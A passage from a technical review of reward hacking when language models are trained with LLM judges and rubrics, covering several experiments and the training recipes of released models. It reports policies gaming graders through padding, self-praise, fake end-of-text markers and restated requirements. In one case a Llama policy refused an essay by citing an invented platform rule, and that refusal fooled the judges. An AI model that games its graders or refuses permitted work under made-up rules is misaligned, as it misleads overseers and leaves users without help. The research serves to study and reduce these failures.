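Some of this loss comes from strictness alone. Llama refused about half of the former-state capitals when rejections were equally frequent but random. To isolate the effect of the pattern, Yue and Vance fixed all the other verdicts at a more lenient level and changed only the 12 on former states. Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all 12, and 90% when it rejected them all. Each condition had three runs, and every run with the 12 rejections had a higher refusal rate than every run with the 12 acceptances.

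If a judge rejects correct answers more often on one topic than on another, the policy can also learn to refuse almost every question on that topic. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained on it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. Overall accuracy and abstention rates hardly reveal such a loss, because a strict judge mainly changes which questions the policy refuses rather than how many.

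Mistakes about individual answers spread much less to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded 35% of wrong answers, chosen with no pattern a model could detect. After training, the grader rewarded 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions. On new questions it rewarded 35% to 36%, which is what chance would give, because the policy had memorized particular answers to particular questions.

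A grader's correct knowledge carries over to new questions just as little. Training with the answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or a judge that saw the reference answers corrected about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training with a grader that didn't know the answers.

Policies do carry the form of an answer over to new questions. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, answers to new questions also got longer in all eight runs. This helps explain why length and self-praise are such effective exploits, because a policy can use them on any prompt, while a single overrated fact helps it on only one.

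The grader with no knowledge was the untrained model. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers from it to each question before training, then rewarded the policy for giving the most common answer if at least 20 of the 32 agreed. Policies trained this way refused only 9% to 11% of the former-state capital questions, and their true reward was on average within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of that of policies trained with the answer key. Fixing the votes in advance probably matters. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy for agreeing with its own current answers, the run collapsed after 150 steps because the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

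The main runs by Yue and Vance used a KL penalty with β = 0.2, which is large for rewards between 0 and 1, but it didn't prevent the loss of the former-state capitals. The penalty applies only to drift on training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect answers to other questions.

The KL penalty did seem to prevent other damage. With it, 8% to 17% of answers to new questions differed from the untrained model's, compared with 22% to 94% without it. In two KL-free runs with a lenient judge, Llama's accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9% to 38.6%, although Qwen's rose by 1.4 points in two similar runs. In one of three KL-free runs with a smaller model, the policy replied to 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted as an answer.

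## Do rubrics or stronger judges solve the problem?

Rubrics and stronger judges both reduce reward hacking, but neither has stopped it. A rubric replaces one overall impression with many narrow questions, which should leave a judge less room for error, and a stronger judge should make fewer mistakes on each question. In experiments with both, policies still learned to get high scores for bad answers.

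### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested rubrics and stronger judges together. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric, and compared two training judges. On the model's responses before GRPO training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

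Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the response fits the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes something undesirable, and a response earns its points by avoiding it. Suppose a rubric gives 5 and 3 points for two facts and −2 for a dangerous claim. A response with only the first fact earns 0.7, or 0.5 if it also makes the dangerous claim. In these runs, every weight in the data was positive, so the penalty part of the formula never applied.

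The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never entered training. Every 25 steps, the panel and the training judge graded the policy's responses to 300 test questions. To separate learning from hacking, the researchers looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. It changed as follows:

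| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Late in the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two thirds of the policy's apparent new gains. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

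The rise in the rate is more informative than its level, because the measure counts only changed verdicts and would therefore include many of a judge's random errors even without any hacking. But the rate would also rise if the policy stopped improving while those errors continued.

HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives more direct evidence of harm. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this drop as a quarter of the gain, but it is about a fifth when calculated from these scores. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

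All of these runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which is light once GRPO has normalized the reward. The policies trained with the weak judge therefore hacked the reward despite a small penalty, and the runs don't show what a heavier one would have done.

### How judges misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to diagnose all 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. The diagnoses fell into three groups of similar size. One criterion, for example, requires the response to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

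In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion, such as mentioning the growth in plasma but not the dilution. In 35%, it treated something implied as stated, for example by giving credit for explaining mild anemia in pregnancy when the response said only that it is common. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting any discussion of blood changes in pregnancy.

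The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A stronger judge apparently makes the same kinds of mistake less often. The policy can exploit all of them with ordinary medical prose, which a KL penalty does little to discourage.

The strong judge's exploitation rate may overstate its errors. On criteria that medical and science experts graded, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as each panel member did. Some of the credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The researchers also trained only one policy per setting, so the differences between runs partly reflect chance.

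### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would enforce only what the rubric contains. To see how much this matters, the researchers compared responses to 500 questions from the untrained model and the final policy of the medical run that used the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the same responses without it.

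The judges without the rubric also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7. The average ratings before and after training were:

| Quality | Medical test questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
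| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the medical test questions, only completeness improved. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of the first group that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

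The policy has to answer without the rubric during training. An extra fact might match one of the criteria, and the rubric rarely deducts points if the fact is wrong or irrelevant. Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, since adding the rubric to the untrained model's prompt raised its panel score from 0.25 to 0.75. Without the rubric in its prompt, the best checkpoint from the medical run with the weak judge reached only 0.38.

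The judges without the rubric may have preferred the untrained model partly because of their instructions. Their prompt told them to count false claims, and to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the very style that training had produced. The preference was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The HealthBench rubrics put more of their weight (22.5%) on things to avoid, but the policy hadn't trained on them, so they can't explain why its responses to those questions deteriorated less.

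Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain a policy with different weights, so their link between the makeup of the rubrics and the decline is a correlation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changed the reward in training for clinical consultations, and suggests that the problem lies in how rubrics add up points. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of ten pieces of general advice. A response that gives all the general advice but doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance gets 20 points out of 30, while a response that only tells the patient to call gets 10.

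Policies trained on such sums covered more of the rubric, but their answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on separate criteria from physicians. In one response, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together, with the wording unchanged, recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it, so length looks more like a symptom than the cause, at least in this setting.

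### Rubrics written by a model

Few developers can pay experts to write a rubric for each of thousands of prompts, so language models write many of them. Giving the model a reference answer seems to help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, cites a comparison in which policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, while those trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0.

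Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether generated rubrics reward an answer for admitting that the evidence doesn't settle the question. One task was to give the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, to one decimal place and without hedging. The supplied documents report no trials of preventing infection, so they can't support such a probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet nevertheless gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if no trials meant no effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

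A stronger judge would not have helped here, because the judge applied the rubric as written.

For each task, a model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and attacked it by writing the highest-scoring answer it could. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this answer and a prepared honest one, and Claude Opus 5 checked the attacking answer against a hidden list of what the documents do and don't support. The rubric failed if the attacking answer violated the list and scored at least as high as the honest one.

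Across 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks, it ranged from 36% to 98%. The rates on the harder tasks are high partly because the researchers chose tasks on which rubrics from at least two of three models had already failed.

Better rubrics are possible for the same 45 tasks. Rubrics built directly from the hidden lists never failed, though the test favored them because the final check used the same lists. A generic rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of the tasks, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that detailed criteria can give an attacker a target. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for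 Claude Sonnet 5.

The failure rate depends heavily on which model does the final check. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, it was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked the answers, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment shows that such failures occur but gives only a rough idea of how common they are.

The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning, and its attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training cannot. In a smaller test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the highest-scoring one. In the 13 tasks with at least one honest answer, the judge never picked a dishonest one. In the other five, the model wrote no honest answers. This is encouraging for light optimization, but picking the best of five amounts to only 0.8 nats of KL divergence, far less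 than a long training run produces.

### Judges that reason before they grade

A judge that writes out its reasoning has a better chance of detecting a trick than one that outputs a score directly. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning judges with the same starting models, instructions and gold judge as in their other experiments, again with β = 0.

The judges started as Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the first stage, distillation, they learned to imitate the reasoning and scores of the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for predicting the gold judge's scores. For a gold score $s$ and a predicted score $\hat s$, the reward was $1 - (\hat s - s)^2/81$, so a prediction off by 3 points earned 0.89. This stage mostly taught the judges to stop producing malformed output (such as endless repetition), which had affected 5% to 10% of their gradings.

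At first the results looked like a success. The policies reached nearly the maximum score from their training judges, and this time the gold score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

The responses of the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B showed how it had done this. One instruction asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, stating that platform rules did not allow it to write text. It then added a marker to suggest that the response was over, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned essays, personal development plans and texts of 350 words. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real, reasoned that the refusal was therefore right, and gave it the top score of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 responses that the researchers inspected.

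The judges' prompt already included an instruction to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor, and it marked where the response began and ended. Liu and colleagues added rules against this particular trick, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. The instructions, the judge and the grading format all differed from those in training. The table shows win rates after the benchmark's usual adjustment for style:

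| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge scoring single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge comparing pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

In the run behind the second row, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge compared responses in pairs, and each response's reward was the share of the group's other responses it beat. The resulting policy instead restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements, which put the competing response at a disadvantage. The policy also inserted false end-of-text markers and repeatedly praised itself. Training with pairwise comparisons took about six times as long, so the researchers tried it with only one starting model.

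The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not become as good at deceiving judges as the Llama policy did. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score peaked higher than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, and then declined.

### Why distillation and long reasoning made a difference

The gold score rose this far only with judges that had learned to reproduce the gold judge's long reasoning. The table lists agreement with the gold judge on the fixed test set and what happened to the gold score in training:

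| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | hacking worse than with 200 tokens |
| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | better, but short of the level below |
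| 8B, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | kept rising |

Two of the judges have the same agreement, 86.0, but led to different outcomes. The contrast is sharper at 4 billion parameters, where skipping distillation lowered agreement by less than one point but brought back the familiar rise and fall.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective. Their results also fit a less favorable explanation. A distilled judge copies how gpt-oss-120b reaches its scores, including its mistakes, so a trick that works on the copy is likely to work on the original. A judge trained only on the final scores probably has different weaknesses, and tricks that exploit those don't raise the gold judge's scores. Longer reasoning may simply make the copy more faithful. The experiments don't separate the two explanations, but the invented policies favor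 the less favorable one, at least for the Llama runs.

The rubrics in the second row came from gpt-oss-120b, which wrote one for each instruction. They raised the agreement of an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, and the fine-tuned judge that used them had the highest agreement in the table. The policies still hacked that judge. A likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b wrote each rubric from the instruction alone, before the policy had produced anything. A rubric written this way can describe a good essay about habits, but it can't cover a trick that the policy discovers hundreds of steps later. The judge also still had to score the response against the rubric without reasoning first.

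Liu and colleagues varied the KL weight only with the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. A KL penalty might have kept the trained model from writing long invented policies, since the starting model would rarely write them in reply to a harmless request, but nobody has tested this.

### A rising gold score can mislead

The usual definition of overoptimization works only if the gold judge doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses. Once a policy has found a weakness they share, the gold score measures how well the policy exploits it. The refusing policy's proxy and gold rewards went up together, so by this definition it was not overoptimized, and a plot of the two rewards would look like successful training.

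In the medical and science runs with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the exploitation rate stayed flat, but those runs lasted about 475 steps. Liu and colleagues trained policies against small copies of the same model, and the policies' scores from the full model began to rise quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Batch sizes and tasks differed, so the step counts aren't exactly comparable, but exploitation might have risen in a longer run.

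Judges from other model families are a partial remedy. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) regraded its policies' answers with two judges that did not see the rubric, one of them deliberately chosen from a different family than the training judge. It argues that a policy could not raise these scores by repeating what had worked in training. That does not always hold, because the Llama policy deceived GPT-4.1 without ever having trained against it. The regrading judges did have a reference answer, which should make invented policies harder to pass off, although the 72-billion-parameter judge described earlier also had one and still accepted empty openings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a remedy for rubric hacking, also measures the hacking with a stronger judge from another family, and cautions that this judge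 is not ground truth.

Someone discovered the refusals by reading them. A person who asked for an essay and got a refusal citing an invented policy would have noticed the problem without a benchmark.

### Which properties of a judge help in training

Developers need another way to identify a good training judge if agreement on a test set doesn't do so. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept the rubrics fixed and changed how the judge applied them. They trained policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger gpt-oss-20b as the judge. A third model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the results against rubrics. The paper doesn't state a KL weight.

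They first compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. The advantage came from the stronger judge, for which ratings won seven of eight. With the weaker judge they won only three. Yet in all four settings with gpt-oss-20b, its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts when compared with the consensus of three stronger models. (The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses in ratings, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

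Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to fewer ties within GRPO's groups, because an eleven-point scale separates responses that would receive the same true-or-false verdict. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings.

Ties can't be the whole explanation. When gpt-oss-20b judged the 1.7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions without explaining its verdicts, 39% of groups had identical rewards, compared with 6% when it explained each verdict first. Yet the two resulting policies scored almost the same on the medical test set, at 0.323 and 0.321.

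The order of verdict and explanation mattered mainly for the weaker judge, which trained the best or joint-best policy in all eight settings when it gave its verdict before its explanation. A poor explanation written first may lead the judge to the wrong verdict, so reasoning first probably helps only if the reasoning is good. Reasoning was valuable in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but their judges had learned to reason from a much stronger model, while the weaker judge here was a small model writing brief justifications.

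Grading all criteria in one call takes less compute than grading each separately, but it trained the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It made the weaker judge more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. On science questions, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other.

Most of these differences are small, often one or two points on a 100-point scale. Because the final scores come from a judge with a rubric, the experiments can show which settings best satisfy a rubric under a stronger judge, but they would not detect the kind of decline that the Scale AI researchers found when they removed the rubric.

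The same judges were also useful without training the policy. When a judge picked the best of 40 responses from the unchanged policy, the score from gpt-oss-120b rose by 17.2 points on average, compared with 7.8 points for the best of four. Choosing from 40 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.7 nats from the original policy, a range in which selecting by these judges' scores still did more good than harm.

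A judge that is larger or scores higher on benchmarks does not always train better policies. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge trained policies about as well as both a 235-billion-parameter judge and a version of Claude Sonnet, a proprietary frontier model. Claude Sonnet favored longer responses, so more outputs from the policy it trained hit the token limit. In *Checking the Checkers*, a judge with a checklist did worse than specialized reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of graders, but trained better policies.

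A strong enough judge can also prevent a collapse in accuracy without measurably improving it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) paired small policies with judges of different strengths on problems with known answers. The share of held-out answers accepted by one judge rose from 57% to 91%, but no pairing clearly improved true accuracy on the 200 held-out problems. Accuracy stayed flat with the strongest Qwen judge and fell with weaker ones, in one case to 2% by step 150.

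Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of 12 pairings, but in the two that the researchers examined more closely, the policies had mostly become more consistent rather than more capable. Accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 13 and 23 points when the policies sampled answers at random, but changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, within the margin of error, when they always took the most probable next token. The policies were more often giving the answers they already favored, and the judge was accepting more of those answers, whether right or wrong.

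## What have developers done in the general-purpose stages of released models?

Developers of released models have limited the damage from learned rewards in several ways, and a strong KL penalty is rarely the main one. They have shortened training on preference rewards, mixed in tasks with verifiable rewards, corrected graders mid-run, and moved reinforcement learning into separate specialist models. Several of these models were trained without a KL penalty. Among the developers discussed here that kept one, only DeepSeek has published its weight, which is small.

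### DeepSeek-R1 and the last 400 steps

DeepSeek trained R1 in two rounds of reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples in between. The first round used rule-based rewards, and the second also aimed to make the model helpful and harmless (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

DeepSeek kept a KL penalty throughout, although R1 is often grouped with the KL-free recipes. It set β to 0.001 for both R1-Zero and R1, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so after the first 400 the penalty no longer measured drift from the base model. The penalty was also very light, since after GRPO's normalization, 100 nats of drift would lower a response's reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

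The clip hardly constrained R1 either. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first round, which put the upper bound on a token's probability ratio at 11 and the lower bound below zero, which had no effect because a ratio can't be negative. DeepSeek found that a lower ε could cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance. With the policy so loosely constrained, the results depended heavily on the quality of the reward model and on how long the policy trained against it.

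DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on the preferences of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. It had V3 compare two candidate responses to each user query four times, randomly assigning them to positions A and B each time because judges often favor one position. It averaged the four judgments and kept the pair only if the scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the whole dataset. That left 66,000 pairs, all on non-reasoning questions. The reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an added output for a single score, and DeepSeek trained it for one pass over the pairs.

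This model scored only the final answer, to minimize interference with the reasoning before it. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and that model scored the reasoning as well as the answer. Each general prompt belonged to one of the two sets, and its response received a reward from the matching model plus a reward for correct format.

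These precautions deal with position bias, noisy labels and a preference for length. However, the filter for clear differences removes comparisons between responses of similar quality from the reward model's training data, and these are the comparisons that GRPO amplifies once most responses in a group are good.

The second round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. It had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the supplement shows that as training with the helpfulness reward model went on, the reward trended upward while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, trended downward. DeepSeek attributes this to the policy learning responses that the reward model overrated, which it says can hurt performance on tasks that require complex reasoning.

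The curve looks like overoptimization, but it shows a programming score, which is not a gold reward for helpfulness. The score could also fall because the policy lost programming ability while its chat answers actually improved. Human ratings of the chat answers at several checkpoints could separate these explanations, as could a second run with the same prompts and a better reward model. DeepSeek's supplement includes neither, and it gives no examples of hacked responses. The graph is good evidence that longer training on this reward was harmful overall, but weaker evidence about the cause.

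In the first round, the policy generated 8,192 responses at a time, which DeepSeek split into 16 batches, one per training step. If the second round kept this setting, as it kept most others, the policy generated new responses only 25 times during the 400 steps of the preference phase. The total would be about 205,000 responses, including those to reasoning problems.

The resets probably affected this phase too. If DeepSeek counted them from the start of the second round, the reference model at step 1,300, when preference rewards began, was the policy from step 1,200. At step 1,600, it would have been replaced by a policy that had already trained on preference rewards for 300 steps. For the last 100 steps, the penalty would not have applied to any exploit the policy had learned before the reset.

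R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 92.3% on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks, compared with 70.0% and 85.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But a version of GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect the preferences for its reward model, so the training resembled the evaluation. R1 also did well in human votes, which are better evidence here. On January 24, 2025, it shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models. The short preference phase at least did not make the model unappealing to users, though the supervised fine-tuning before it probably contributed to this result.

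### A different penalty for each domain

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that mixes reasoning, general alignment and agent tasks (using tools over many steps), whereas DeepSeek's previous generation left general tasks to the end. DeepSeek merged the stages because a model trained in separate stages tends to forget earlier skills. Such forgetting is also the rival explanation for R1's falling programming score. Rules graded the reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, an LLM judge replaced R1's reward model and used a separate rubric for each prompt.

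The training objective has a KL penalty, but DeepSeek found that the best strength varies by domain. In some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none could give better results. This fits the GSM8K experiments described earlier, in which the penalty was more useful when the reward came from a judge than when it came from a rule.

DeepSeek does not give weights for individual domains or say which ones need a stronger penalty. General tasks are the natural guess because a model grades them, but the same observation would arise if a penalty mainly helped to stabilize long agent tasks, whatever the grader.

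Unlike R1's version of GRPO, V3.2's version leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, so each domain's penalty keeps its strength relative to the reward.

This mixed stage ran for thousands of steps, far more than the 400 steps for which R1 trained with preference rewards. By then DeepSeek had also changed the grader, the penalty, the KL estimator and the mix of tasks, so the comparison can't show which of these changes made longer training possible.

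### General training without a penalty

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already trained a model on general tasks with no KL penalty. It first trained its M1 reasoning model (2025) on problems that rules could grade, then gradually mixed in 25,000 general samples. For prompts without a known correct answer, an LLM judge compared each response with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1.

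The judge tended to score long outputs above better, shorter ones. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax tried to correct this by training the judge on responses of many lengths, adding adversarial examples and refining the architecture. These measures often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. MiniMax therefore monitored for the bias during training and recalibrated the judge as soon as the policy wrote longer outputs without solving more tasks or reasoning more deeply. It also clipped and normalized the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

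M1's training supports the controlled experiments' finding that a judge can pass offline checks and still reward the wrong behavior when a policy trains on it. It also shows that general training without a KL penalty can produce a competitive model when the developer keeps correcting the grader. MiniMax describes the procedure without numbers, so it is hard to tell how much correction the run needed or how much padding remained.

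MiniMax left out the KL term again for its next models. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), every reinforcement learning stage mixes reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks. Early stages emphasize reasoning and general tasks, and later ones shift toward coding and agent work, where tests can check much of the output. R1 and M1 used the opposite order, with general tasks last. MiniMax chose the mixture to prevent forgetting and interference between domains. It may also help that the policy no longer trains mainly on learned rewards near the end, when it has drifted furthest from its starting point.

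The M2 models also learned role-play from the reactions of real users. MiniMax treated this feedback as contaminated, so it used causal inference and corrections for known biases to isolate signs of quality. To limit reward hacking, it also monitored the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are. It built a benchmark that deducts points for specific failures, such as breaking character or contradicting the story, because it believed people can identify failures more objectively than successes. MiniMax reports that the benchmark correlates strongly with online engagement. But engagement is itself a proxy, and a flattering or addictive character might score well on it.

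The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and code, gives the most explicit defense of omitting the KL penalty. For *Olmo 3* (2025), it trained on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. It scored responses with rules where possible and used an LLM judge for chat. It removed the KL term to allow freer updates and reported that this caused no overoptimization or instability. The policy did drift, and its measured KL divergence grew over the run.

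The scores of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning allow a partial check:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 48.6 | 46.2 |
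| Safety | 67.7 | 70.7 |

These results show no sign of a collapse, but they are better evidence that the chat reward did not damage other skills than that it improved chat. The large gains are in instruction following, where programs can check many of the constraints, while the chat score rose by only 1.5 points. AlpacaEval also relies on an LLM judge, so it might reward some of the same weaknesses as the training judge.

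The length of the larger model's run is more reassuring. The institute trained the 32-billion-parameter version for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 steps for a later release, Olmo 3.1, and found that performance had still not leveled off. Liu and colleagues saw severe hacking within 1,200 steps, but their policies trained only on the judge's scores, while chat was one of four domains in Olmo's mixture.

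### Combining several graders

Mixing rewards within a single response is another common approach, but the weights can be misleading. MiniCPM-V 4.5 (2025) is an 8-billion-parameter model for text, images and video. Its developers trained it with GRPO, removed the KL penalty to improve stability, and used the reward

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{repetition}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\tilde R_{\text{preference}}.$$

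The last term comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. The tilde means the developers subtract the mean score for the prompt and divide by the standard deviation.

If the accuracy reward lies between 0 and 1, the learned preference reward varies at least as much on almost every prompt, even though it is multiplied by one half. Standardizing and then halving the preference scores gives them a standard deviation of 0.5 in every group whose scores differ at all. The accuracy reward's standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches that value only when half the responses get 0 and half get 1. When all the answers in a group are correct and well formatted, the preference reward supplies the entire training signal.

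In early experiments, the reward model scored long reasoning poorly and made training unstable, because such text was unlike its training data. The developers then had it score only the final answer, as DeepSeek did for R1. This removes the least familiar text from the reward model's input, which is one purpose of a KL penalty.

Zhipu AI combined several kinds of grader in the general-purpose stages of GLM-4.5 (2025) and GLM-5 (2026). It left the KL term out of reasoning training for both models, in GLM-5's case to speed up improvement. It did not specify a KL setting for the general-purpose stages, so they are not evidence for or against using a KL penalty there.

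For instruction following in GLM-4.5, Zhipu combined fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model. Scores on an instruction-following benchmark rose along with the reward, and Zhipu saw no clear evidence of hacking up to about 1,000 steps. However, instruction following is an easy case because rules can directly check requirements such as length or format, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks such as writing condolence letters or giving advice.

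Zhipu also trained against rare faults in a separate stage. Problems such as mixed languages or endless repetition often appeared in fewer than 1% of GLM-4.5's outputs, so penalties during ordinary training corrected them slowly. A policy is rarely penalized for something it rarely does, which is the reverse of the exposure estimate by Lyu and colleagues. Zhipu collected prompts that were likely to trigger the faults and trained on those.

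For GLM-5, Zhipu combined rules, scalar reward models and LLM judges. It considers rules precise but limited in coverage, scalar reward models efficient and low in noise but easier to exploit, and LLM judges harder to exploit but noisier. It also added answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written answers tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose. These judgments are plausible, but Zhipu did not publish a comparison of each grader alone with all three together.

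### From one mixed run to many specialists

Several developers now train a specialist model for each domain and then combine the specialists into one model. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as widely adopted and cites DeepSeek, Xiaomi and GLM.

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists in six domains, as well as for writing and general questions, and used them to generate the supervised training data for the final model. A model trained on these data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and mixed reinforcement learning then closed the gap. For V4, DeepSeek replaced the mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

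In on-policy distillation, the student model writes its own responses, and the specialists act as teachers. At each position the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. With teachers $\pi_{E_1}$ to $\pi_{E_N}$ and weights $w_i$, the student minimizes

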